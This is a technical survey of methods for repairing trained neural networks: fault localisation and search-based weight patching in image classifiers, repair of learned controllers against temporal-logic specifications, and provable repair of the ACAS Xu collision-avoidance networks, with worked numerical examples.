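# Repairing neural network controllers: finding and retraining the parts responsible for a fault, and the limits of doing so in dynamical systems

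## What it means to repair a trained network

Repairing a neural network means changing it after training so that its known faults disappear and the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Most repair methods come from work on image classifiers, where a fault is a wrong label for a single image. For example, a network in a car's camera system might label a half-shaded speed-limit sign as a stop sign. Anyone who looks at the image can supply the right label.

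A network that controls a system can fail without any single output being wrong in the way a label is wrong. *AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song et al., 2023) describes an adaptive cruise controller, which reads the state of its own car and of the car ahead and outputs an acceleration. The gap between the cars must always stay above a fixed limit. In the paper's example, the controller starts to brake too late and the gap falls below the limit for a while, though each acceleration it output would have been fine in some other situation.

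Both networks consist of the same parts. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes on the sum. In the common ReLU design, it passes on zero if the sum is negative. Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Large networks have millions or billions of weights and biases. The small network in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) has eight inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, which makes 144 + 272 + 17 = 433 weights and biases.

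Gradient training sets these numbers. The training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, changes every weight slightly in its direction, and repeats. Nusrat and Nusrat ran 40,000 of these steps on their 433 numbers. Controllers learn either from recorded pairs of state and action or by trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning). Either way, nobody picks the individual weights, and usually nobody can say what one is for, which is the main reason repair is difficult.

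### The problem and how to score an answer

Repairing a network N means finding a new network N′ that is correct on the failing set F (inputs N gets wrong), still correct on the passing set P (inputs N gets right), and close to N. Practical versions loosen the first two requirements. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), for instance, accepts a repair if a measure of the violation drops below a threshold τ and accuracy on clean data falls by no more than a tolerance ε.

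There are two ways to measure how close a repaired network N′ is to the original network N. One is to measure how many weights change, or by how much. The other is to compare the networks' outputs, for example by finding the largest difference between N(x) and N′(x) over all inputs x. Fu and Li (2021) argue for the second in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, because changing even one weight can alter the output for every input. A weight near the input helps compute almost every output, so a repair that changes only three weights may still have a large effect on the network's behavior.

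Three measures recur in the experiments. The repair rate is the share of inputs the network got wrong before the repair that it now gets right. The second measure counts broken cases, which are inputs that passed before the repair and fail after it, usually as a share of the whole test set. The third is generalisation, which is whether the repair also corrects failures of the same kind that the method never saw. A method could memorise the members of F, so a fair test keeps some failures back for scoring. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some earlier evaluations used part of the test data to repair the networks.

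The first two measures are easy to misread side by side because the repair rate is a percentage of the faults, while the broken rate is a percentage of all inputs. If a network gets 90 of 100 inputs right, a repair rate of 50% fixes five inputs and a broken rate of 6% breaks six, so the repaired network is worse than the original. You et al. ran 16 methods on five image networks and found a tension between fixing faults and introducing new ones in nearly every case. One method, Editable Training, fixed 36.49% of the faults but introduced new ones on 12.39% of test inputs. A very cautious method broke nothing, but it also fixed nothing on four of the five networks. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network fixed more than 5% of the faults without losing accuracy.

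### Retraining, and the case for touching less

The obvious remedy is to add the failures, with their correct answers, to the training data and train again, either from scratch or by continuing from the current weights (fine-tuning). Fu and Li point out that neither method guarantees that the known failures are gone or that no new ones have appeared. They add that retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation and needs the original data, which an owner who bought the network may not have. Fine-tuning needs less of both, but it can overwrite things the network learned earlier.

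Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws in networks that screen radiotherapy planning requests against four rules, mostly by arranging the training data so that the network never needed to learn one of the rules. They then gave the weights and the written rules to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. However, it recognized only two of five healthy networks as healthy. Fine-tuning repaired all 18 flawed networks but changed nearly every parameter. The fine-tuning data included the cases that the flaw had hidden, which in effect showed the network where the problem was.

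Small edits like these assume, as most targeted repair does, that a few parts of the network carry the fault. *DeepFault* (2019) gives each neuron a suspiciousness score, which rises with the neuron's involvement in failing runs relative to passing ones, and assumes that the highest-scoring neurons are badly trained and contribute more to the wrong decisions. Finding such parts is called fault localisation, an idea borrowed from ordinary software, where a bug is actually on some line of code.

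Whether a trained network has anything like a faulty line of code is an empirical question, and the results of You and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Methods that adjust the whole network repaired 14.82% of faults on average, compared with 7.32% for methods that pick out neurons and 5.99% for those that work on a layer or add structure. Whole-network methods also accounted for 10 of the 11 good outcomes, though they broke slightly more than neuron-level methods did (1.94% against 1.72%). The case for localisation therefore rests on using less computation, not needing the training data, and making a change small enough to inspect, rather than on generally fixing more faults.

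Even a fault deliberately confined to a small share of the weights can be hard to isolate. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks, changing at most 3% of the weights. The bugs mask one another, so undoing any one alone recovers less than 20% of the lost performance. Other AI agents then tried to restore the networks by editing weights, without using gradients. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most models recovered between 10% and 38%. Agents usually found the bugs, but then often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet improved. Any method that judges parts one at a time can make the same mistake.

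Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave a language model the weights of a network controlling a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a strip. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that the original network succeeded in none of 256 attempts and that, after one edit to 3.5% of its weights, it succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. Maier cautions that this is one task and one edit. The original network also never succeeded, so its passing set was empty. The result therefore shows that an edit can fix failures, but not that it can do so without breaking cases that already passed.

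### Ways of making the change

*PRUNE* (2025) divides repair into retraining, modifying weights and adding a patch. Weight modification covers two rather different procedures, so there are three families of alternatives to retraining.

The first approach, search, picks out suspicious weights, tries new values for them and keeps the values that score best on F and P, as *Arachne* (2019) does for image classifiers. It requires only the ability to run the network, but it gives no guarantee about inputs outside F and P.

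The second approach expresses the requirement as constraints on the weights and uses a solver to satisfy them. *NNrepair* (2021) first locates the parts of the network likely to be responsible for the fault, then solves for small changes to them, one output class at a time, because solving for all classes together would not scale. The problem is also logically harder than checking a fixed network, because the solver has to find a single change that makes the output acceptable for every input in some region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies this problem when at most k weights may change. If the new values come from a finite grid, the problem is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. If they can be any real numbers, the upper bound is a different class, defined over the reals. Repair tools commonly search over real numbers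 and round afterwards, and on this analysis the rounding changes the problem being solved.

The third family leaves the old weights alone and adds a patch. Fu and Li's toy example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, and its output should lie between 0 and 2:

y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

At (0.9, 0.9) the neurons give 1.7 and 0.9, so y = 2.6, which is too high. Wherever both neurons are active, the network computes the linear function 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, whose largest value is 3, at the corner (1, 1). Subtracting a third of that function in this region brings the maximum down to 2 and never pushes the output below 0. It also corrects every other bad input in the region, including ones nobody had found. To confine the correction to this region, Fu and Li add a small support network that outputs 1 inside it and falls quickly to 0 outside, and they use this output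 to switch the correction on and off. However, You et al. found that the method needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, which ruled out several of their image networks.

### When the network's output changes its next input

A controller's answers have consequences for the controller. Engineers call the thing it drives the plant: a car, an engine, a robot arm. If x(t) is the state at step t, π the controller and f the plant's dynamics, then

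x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

In closed loop, the controller reads the state and chooses an action, the plant moves to a new state, and the controller reads that. Judging the network in open loop, one state and one action at a time, is not enough, because a repaired controller will steer the plant into states that the old one never visited. The action that made a violation inevitable may also come many steps before the violation appears, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

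The failing and passing sets therefore now consist of whole runs, or the starting states that produce them. There is no list of correct actions, so a specification of the whole system replaces the labels (*Summary of Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*). Fixing some runs can still make others fail. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the fact that one set of weights has to work for all starting states, and they warn that success from every one may be impossible.

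The usual language for specifications is signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities about measured quantities with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each tied to a time interval. A cruise-control requirement from Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reads

□[0,50] (d_rel ≥ d_safe + 1.4 · v_ego ∧ v_ego ≤ 30).

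The box means "always", here for 50 seconds. The gap must be at least a fixed safe distance plus 1.4 times the car's own speed, and that speed must not exceed 30.

Besides true or false, the logic yields a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the specification. (In work on classifiers "robustness" usually means resistance to small disturbances of the input, a different thing.) The rules build up from the inequalities. For "gap at least 10 m", the value at one instant is the gap minus 10. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "not" flips the sign, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. Here is "gap always at least 10 m" on a run of five readings:

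| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 25 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Gap − 10 | 15 | 8 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

The minimum is −2, so the run violates the specification by 2 m. If a changed controller brakes a little earlier and the lowest gap becomes 9 m, the value rises to −1. The run still fails, but the increase can guide a search procedure in a way that a plain "fail" cannot. However, the value doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, so a dip to 8 m for one second scores the same as a dip to 8 m for ten. When a specification joins a gap requirement and a speed requirement with "and", the calculation compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units partly determines which violation counts as worse.

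Test runs cover only the starting states that somebody tried, and a car can start from infinitely many. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from a whole region of starting states. Suppose the initial gap lies anywhere between 20 and 25 m. A verification program passes that entire range through the controller and the dynamics to get the range for the next step, then repeats the process. Kresse and colleagues do this with boxes, which have one interval per quantity and are large enough to include every possible trajectory. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is certified safe for the number of steps computed. If at some step the new boxes all fit inside the previous ones, it is also safe at every later step.

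The boxes can include states the system never reaches, so the test can confirm safety but can't confirm a violation. A computed range that dips to 9.5 m may contain a real violation, or only slack that has built up from rounding outwards. Better computation can't remove this problem in general, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently broad classes of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning that no algorithm settles every case.

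### Faults outside the weights

Repairing a network this way assumes that its weights are the right place to intervene. In *AutoRepair*, Lyu and colleagues explicitly assume that the controller's decisions cause the unsafe behaviour, rather than a bad sensor or a failing brake.

The fault may instead be in the training program. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such faults, including an unsuitable loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces), a learning rate that makes the training steps too large or too small, a missing layer, and mistakes in preparing the data. Tools for these faults propose changes to the code or its settings. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT monitor training for known symptoms, Neuralint checks the program's structure against 23 rules, and AutoTrainer tries standard remedies, such as a different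 learning rate, and continues training.

The best localisation tool reached an average recall of 0.31, finding under a third of the known faults, and 0.61 when Kim and colleagues also accepted alternative fixes that worked equally well. GPT-4, an older language model, reached 0.91. Random search over training settings often beat AutoTrainer.

The two kinds of fault differ more in where they are repaired than in where they began. Editing three numbers removed the flaws that Nusrat and Nusrat studied, but those flaws came from the training data, which would produce them again in the next network trained on it. An owner who can't retrain may have to accept that. An owner who can retrain, and who finds the same failure in every newly trained copy, should check the code and the data before ranking any weights.

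## Image classifiers: finding suspicious weights and searching for better ones

### Counting active neurons

Programmers often look for a bug by running a program's tests and recording which lines of code each test executes. A line that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones is a good place to start looking. They call the record a program spectrum and the method spectrum-based fault localisation. In 2019 *DeepFault* applied the method to neural networks, with neurons in place of lines.

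A line of code either runs or does not, whereas a neuron outputs a number, so the method needs a threshold above which a neuron counts as active. For every neuron between the input and output layers, it counts the failing inputs on which the neuron is active (a_F) and the passing inputs on which it is active (a_P). With N_F failing and N_P passing inputs in total, two standard formulas turn the counts into a suspiciousness score:

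Tarantula = (a_F / N_F) / (a_F / N_F + a_P / N_P)

Ochiai = a_F / √(N_F · (a_F + a_P))

Suppose a network gets 20 inputs wrong and 80 right. Neuron A is active on 16 of the failures and 24 of the successes. Its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, and its Ochiai score is 16 / √(20 × 40) = 0.57. Here it is beside two other neurons:

| Neuron | Active on failing inputs (of 20) | Active on passing inputs (of 80) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
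|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Tarantula ranks B first because B is almost never active on passing inputs, although it is also inactive in 14 of the 20 failures. Ochiai ranks A first because A is active in most of the failures. Neuron C is active on every input, so its activity doesn't distinguish failures from passes, but Ochiai still scores it nearly as high as B. The choice of formula also matters on real networks. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, often flag the same neurons, while Tarantula flags a different set, particularly in convolutional networks (the standard design for images, which slides small filters across the image).

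*DeepFault* then alters correctly classified images to make the highest-scoring neurons more active. The altered images look much like the originals, but the network often mislabels them. This is evidence that strongly activating these neurons can cause errors, but it doesn't show that they caused the network's original errors. *DeepFault* doesn't change the weights.

### From neurons to individual weights

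A suspicious neuron can have hundreds of incoming weights, and a repair has to change some of them. Arachne therefore scores weights directly, which also removes the need for an activity threshold. The first version, described in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), considered only the weights that feed the last layer. It reduced the most frequent error by 27.5% in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The later version considers the whole network and uses a different search method.

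It computes two quantities for each weight. The first is the size of the loss gradient, ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the network's error changes as the weight changes. The second is the forward impact, which is how much the weight contributes to the network's output. Take the weight w_ij that carries the output o_i of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Its forward impact is

(o_i w_ij / Σ_l o_l w_lj) × ∂O/∂o_j.

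The fraction is this weight's share of neuron j's total input, and the second factor is how much the final output O changes per unit change in neuron j. If the weight supplies 0.6 of the input and the second factor is 0.5, the forward impact is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Choosing weights by gradient alone gave worse results in *Arachne*. The paper suggests this is because a weight can have a steep gradient while carrying little signal. The search would then have to change that weight a lot to correct anything, and a large change is more likely to disrupt the network's behavior on other inputs.

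So far nothing separates weights that matter for failures from weights that matter for everything. Arachne computes both quantities on the failing inputs and again on an equal number of randomly chosen passing inputs, and divides:

score = (value on failing inputs) / (1 + value on passing inputs).

The 1 prevents division by zero. But when the values are far below 1, it also keeps the denominator close to 1, so the passing inputs barely influence the score.

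Each weight now has a gradient score and an impact score, and Arachne keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both (the Pareto front). Suppose four weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). The third drops out because the second scores higher on both, and the other three stay. In a network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this left an average of 7.6 weights out of about 79,000.

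### Searching for new values

Arachne looks for better values with differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. It keeps a population of 100 candidate patches, each a list of new values for the chosen weights, and draws the starting values from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the weights in the same layer. To challenge a candidate, it picks three others at random and combines them:

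v = x₁ + s(x₂ − x₃),

where s is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the three candidates hold 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25 for some weight and s is 0.8, the challenger gets 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.50. Each weight takes its new value with a probability of 0.7. If the challenger is at least as fit as the candidate, it takes the candidate's place. As the candidates become more alike, the differences between them shrink and the search takes finer steps. It ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the best candidate has not changed for ten.

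The fitness function defines what counts as better. An input scores 1 if the patched network labels it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if not, where the loss measures how wrong the answer is. Then

fitness = (sum of scores on passing inputs) + α × (sum of scores on failing inputs).

The fraction rewards partial progress. If the loss on a failing input falls from 3 to 1, its fraction rises from 0.25 to 0.5, even though its label is still wrong. The ceiling of 1 means the search gains nothing by making the network more confident about answers it already gets right.

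The number α sets how heavily repairs are weighted relative to breaks, and its default value is 10. At that setting, correcting a failing input that had a loss of 3 adds 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 to the fitness. A passing input that becomes wrong with a loss of 1 subtracts only 0.5, so a patch that corrects that one failure would raise the fitness even if it broke 14 such inputs.

### What Arachne repaired

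On CIFAR-10, the most frequent error was labelling cats as dogs. With α at 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α at 1, accuracy on cats rose by only 5.7 points and accuracy on dogs fell by 3.8. Much of the repair therefore consisted of moving the boundary between the two classes so that the network labelled more animals as cats.

*Arachne*'s main comparison covered the three most frequent kinds of error in each of five classifiers for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB (photographs of German road signs). On images not used in training or repair, Arachne's patches corrected an average of 61.3% of the targeted errors, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, an earlier method. Apricot trains extra networks on parts of the training data and moves the original weights towards those of the networks that classify a failing input correctly. Each repair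 took 1.6 to 9.6 hours with Apricot and 2 to 23 minutes with Arachne.

The comparison somewhat favoured Arachne, because Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy and the experiment cut its extra training from 20 passes through the data to five. Apricot was also run once per error, while Arachne was run 30 times. Arachne's repairs reduced overall accuracy, in the worst case from 76.4% to 74.0% on the test data.

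The 61.3% figure also depends on repairing one kind of error at a time. When the failing set was a random tenth of a network's errors, Arachne corrected 10.8% of that set on CIFAR-10, 8.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on GTSRB. Changing a few weights can shift one boundary between classes, but the errors in a mixed set require different changes to those weights.

A fairness test showed a similar pattern. A gender classifier trained mostly on photographs of men misclassified 13.2% of women and 2.7% of men. After the repair, it misclassified 11.5% of women and 5.6% of men. The gap narrowed by 4.6 percentage points, but 2.9 of those points came from more errors on men.

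### Other ways to choose

Later methods changed how to choose the parts, how to adjust them, or both. CARE (2022) estimates each neuron's causal effect on the unwanted behaviour, then searches for new weights with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a set of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. I-REPAIR (2022) is for owners who have only a few examples and no training data. It uses gradients to find weights that influence failures more than successes, then trains only those weights with ordinary gradient methods. INNER (2024) uses a probe to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, then adjusts the worst ones until the features they compute on failing inputs resemble those on normal inputs.

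In April 2026, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* introduced SHARPEN, a repair method that uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add across all the teams they could join. Here the players are neurons and the team's result is the network's output. Exact values would take far too long to compute, so SHARPEN uses an approximation that needs one backward pass through the network. It computes each neuron's value in the faulty network and in a clean one, and uses the difference as the neuron's suspiciousness score. It averages these scores to find the most suspicious layers, then uses the individual scores to select neurons within them.

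SHARPEN searches for new weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which weights work best when changed together. That ought to help with faults that mask one another, like the ones Faro and colleagues planted, but the experiments did not test this. They covered backdoors, small adversarial changes to images, and unfairness. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, such as a patch of pixels that makes the network output the attacker's chosen label. In one CIFAR-10 network, the trigger worked 97% of the time. SHARPEN cut that rate by 99% in about half a minute, and accuracy fell by 0.6%. In a larger network with the same kind of backdoor, accuracy fell by 11.3%.

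For backdoors, the clean network in this procedure is the same network before the attack. An owner who still had that copy could go back to using it. A network with ordinary errors has no such clean copy, so the backdoor results are little evidence of how well the scores would locate the cause of an ordinary mistake.

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) extended Arachne to transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, and feed-forward blocks, which have neurons between two layers of weights. RepTran works on the last feed-forward block. It scores each neuron there by multiplying two numbers: how much the variability of the neuron's activity differs between right and wrong answers, and how active the neuron is on average when the answer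 is wrong. RepTran then multiplies Arachne's two scores for each weight by the score of the neuron it connects to, averages the results, and passes the highest-scoring weights to differential evolution.

Ishimoto and colleagues built 18 fault benchmarks from two sets of photographs, one with 100 classes and the other with 200. Each benchmark targets one frequent kind of error, such as mistaking one class for another or missing members of a class. With 472 weights, RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors in new images and made 1.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. The original Arachne corrected 17.1% of the errors and made 0.2% of the correct answers wrong.

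Even a break rate of 1.5% can mean that a repair breaks more images than it corrects, because few images have the targeted error. In RepTran's best case, the test set held 21 images with the targeted error, and the repair corrected 20 of them. It also broke 0.9% of roughly 9,100 correct answers, or about 80 images. In the case with the most damage, it corrected about 12 images and broke about 490. A repair may also correct errors outside its target, which neither rate counts, so these figures don't give the net change in accuracy. Still, such a repair makes sense only when the targeted error is much more serious than the errors that replace it.

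### Neurons, layers or the whole network

The developers of each method chose the networks and errors they tested it on, so the results above are hard to compare. The comparison by You and colleagues tested all 16 methods under the same conditions: six that adjust the whole network, two that work on layers and eight that work on neurons. The five networks had 8 to 249 layers, and their tasks ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Methods that needed examples beyond the training data drew them from a separate repair set. The researchers used a second set to choose the best version of each repaired network and a third to score it, and they ran each experiment three times.

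Whole-network methods repaired about twice as many faults as neuron-level methods and were the only group to improve overall accuracy. The average relative change in accuracy was +0.17% for whole-network methods, −0.50% for layer-level methods and −1.01% for neuron-level methods. You et al. suggest that neurons work in combination, so changing a few of them disrupts the others and fits the repair too closely to the failing examples.

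Repair was harder on the larger networks. Apricot corrected over 70% of faults in the digit network but only 2.62% in ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, and on ImageNet the network lost more than a tenth of its accuracy after Apricot's repairs. Arachne corrected at most 0.34% of the faults on ImageNet. The larger networks also had more classes and harder images to classify, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

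The study also measured side effects that accuracy does not capture, including changes in robustness to small image alterations designed to mislead the network. Apricot cut the success rate of such attacks on the digit network by about 70%. HUDD, which retrains on a small selection of representative failures, made networks easier to attack in every case, perhaps because the networks adapted too closely to those few examples. Arachne was among the three worst methods on three of the five networks. INNER's repair of the digit network raised the attack success rate to 99.7%.

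INNER nevertheless did best on fairness, which You and colleagues measured as the difference in true and false positive rates between groups. It narrowed the difference by 34% in a network that classifies faces and by 8% in one that classifies objects. The layer-level method 3M-DNN widened the difference by 44% on faces. No method was in the top group on every measure.

Methods that changed the network more tended to fix more errors but also introduce more. Among the neuron-level methods, I-REPAIR broke 4.05% of test inputs on average and Arachne broke 0.48%. You et al. tried to limit this damage by keeping the original network and combining its predictions with the repaired network's by voting. On five randomly chosen repairs, this reduced the side effects and kept accuracy fairly high, but it requires running both networks.

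Neuron-level repair did not reliably save time either. On the digit network, Arachne took 72 seconds and HUDD took 65. On ImageNet, Arachne took nearly 8 hours and HUDD took 12 hours, but I-REPAIR took more than 144 hours. Neuron-level methods were at least easy to apply. Five of the eight ran on all five networks, compared with three of the six whole-network methods and neither of the two layer-level methods.

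### Does localisation beat picking weights at random?

If localisation finds the parts responsible for a fault, searching over those parts should work better than the same search over randomly chosen ones. *Arachne* first tested localisation on planted faults. It added noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the network's answers changed, then checked how high that weight ranked. The altered weight ranked above a randomly chosen other weight more than 99% of the time on all three image sets. However, the experiment altered only weights with an above-average effect on the output, which a gradient-based method should find most easily.

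The next table covers natural errors, which are the more relevant test. It shows Arachne's repairs of a random tenth of each network's errors, with the same number of weights chosen by each of three methods. The last column is the average change in the number of correct answers over the whole test set.

| Images | Weights chosen by | Errors repaired | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
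|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Both scores | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient only | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random choice | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Both scores | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient only | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random choice | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| GTSRB | Both scores | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| GTSRB | Gradient only | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
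| GTSRB | Random choice | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

(The paper's text gives the first break rate as 0.31%, but only 3.1% fits the net change.) Localisation repaired more errors than random choice on every set. On two of the three, though, random choice left the network with more correct answers overall, because changing the randomly chosen weights had so little effect, good or bad.

The advantage over random choice is much larger in the 2026 experiments. When each method selected 472 weights, RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors and random choice corrected 8.3%. In SHARPEN's backdoor test, changing the top-ranked neurons cut the attack's success by 99%, while changing the same number of random neurons cut it by 0.5%. For racial unfairness in a network that predicts income, the reductions were 91% and 36%, so the search made some progress there even with random neurons.

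These results show that the scores find weights through which a search can change the network's behaviour. It is less clear whether those weights are responsible for the fault, and Ishimoto and colleagues provide some evidence that they are not. They built a version of Arachne that can select any number of its top-scoring weights, and compared it with RepTran at four weight counts on both image sets. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of the eight comparisons, so most of its lead over the original Arachne came from changing more weights (472, compared with about 11). Yet the two methods mostly chose different weights, with a median overlap of 0.13, where 0 means no weights in common and 1 means identical sets.

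Many different sets of influential weights probably give a search enough control to correct the same errors. If the fault sat in particular weights instead, two methods that repair it about equally well should largely agree on where it is. A direct test would compare these methods with one that chooses weights only for their influence on the output, ignoring which inputs fail, but none of these experiments included that comparison.

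Ishimoto and colleagues also skipped localisation within the block and fine-tuned all of its roughly 4.7 million weights until the network got every failing example right. Compared with RepTran, this corrected 10% more of the targeted errors on average and broke 20% more correct answers. It took at most 3% as long as RepTran in 17 of the 18 benchmarks.

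## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: repair with a mathematical guarantee

Searching over suspicious weights can produce a network that gets every test image right but may still fail on an untested one. Provable repair can guarantee acceptable outputs for a whole set of inputs, even an infinite one, if we can specify the inputs and the acceptable outputs exactly. This is hard for images, because no formula defines the set of all cat pictures. An encounter between two aircraft is easier to specify because a few numbers describe it.

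### The networks and their requirements

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A very large lookup table originally supplied the advisories, and 45 small networks now approximate it to save memory and time. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

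Each network takes five measurements of the encounter as input and computes a score for every advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, as *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) explains. With six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, each network has about 13,300 weights and biases.

Ten standard safety properties apply to these networks, and each property covers some of the 45. *Prophecy* (2025) writes them as A ⇒ B, meaning that if the input lies in region A, the output must satisfy B. Fu and Li give an example for HCAS, a simplified version of the system with three inputs. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise "strong right". "Near" means that both of the intruder's coordinates lie between 10 and 5,000, and "from the left" means that its angle lies between −π and −π/2.

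The networks suit research on provable repair because they are small enough for exact analysis and contain real faults. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues report in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* that 35 of the 45 networks violate at least one property. Other researchers count 36, and the difference comes from numerical rounding.

### Turning repair into a linear program

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the same neurons are active, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a tiny network to show why this helps and where the difficulty lies. For inputs above 0, it computes

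y = −A + B, where A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 1).

Between 0 and 1, only A is active, so y = −x. Above 1, both neurons are active, so y = −x + (x − 1) = −1.

Suppose B's weight on x rises from 1 to 2, so that B = max(0, 2x − 1). B now rises more steeply and becomes active at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. The same weight therefore affects both the function within a region and the location of the region's border. As a weight changes, the output for a fixed input can switch from one formula to another. A large network has far too many combinations of switches to try, and repairing even a single layer is NP-hard.

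Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines only which neurons are active. The other, the value channel, computes the output. A neuron in the value channel passes on its input, even if negative, when the matching neuron in the activation channel is active, and outputs 0 otherwise. The two copies start out identical, so together they compute the same function as the original network.

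The repair changes one layer of the value channel. The regions can't move, so the output at any given input x is now exactly linear in the weight changes Δ:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x) · Δ,

where J(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. A linear program can then find the smallest Δ that meets the requirement. Linear programs minimise a quantity under linear inequalities, and standard solvers handle very large ones quickly.

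In the example, the output at x = 0.5 should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. The original network gives −0.5 and −1. Let a and b be the changes to the weights on x in A and B. The requirements become

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b ≤ 0.

The upper limit in the first line requires a to be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the lower limit in the second line requires b to be at least 1.133. These two values give the smallest repair, measured by the sum of the changes. The last column of this table shows the result of putting the new weights into an ordinary network with one channel.

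| Input | Required output | Original | Repaired, two channels | Same weights, one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 to −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.73 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 to 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the ordinary network, B becomes active at x = 0.47 and adds 0.07 to the output at x = 0.5, which spoils the repair. The two-channel network avoids this, but its output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1, where B switches on. Fu and Li object to such jumps, which would matter most in a controller that outputs a steering angle or a force, because it could respond very differently to two almost identical states.

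The same calculation covers infinitely many inputs. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Within each region the output is a straight line, so it stays in range if both ends do, and checking x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough. At x = 0.5, a must be at least −0.2, and at x = 1 it must be at most −0.2. Setting a = −0.2 and b = 0 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at the three points, so changing one weight from 1 to 0.8 meets the requirement on the whole interval. With more input variables, the regions are polytopes (shapes with flat sides), and the program checks their corners.

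If the linear program has no solution, that proves that no change to this layer of the value channel can meet the requirement. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair each of ten layers of an image network on 752 photographs, most of which it misclassified. Seven layers had a repair, two provably had none, and the computation for one ran out of time. The repair with the fewest side effects took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning took between 1.4 and 2.6 hours and lowered it by 13 to 15 points. The guarantee covers only the photographs in the requirement.

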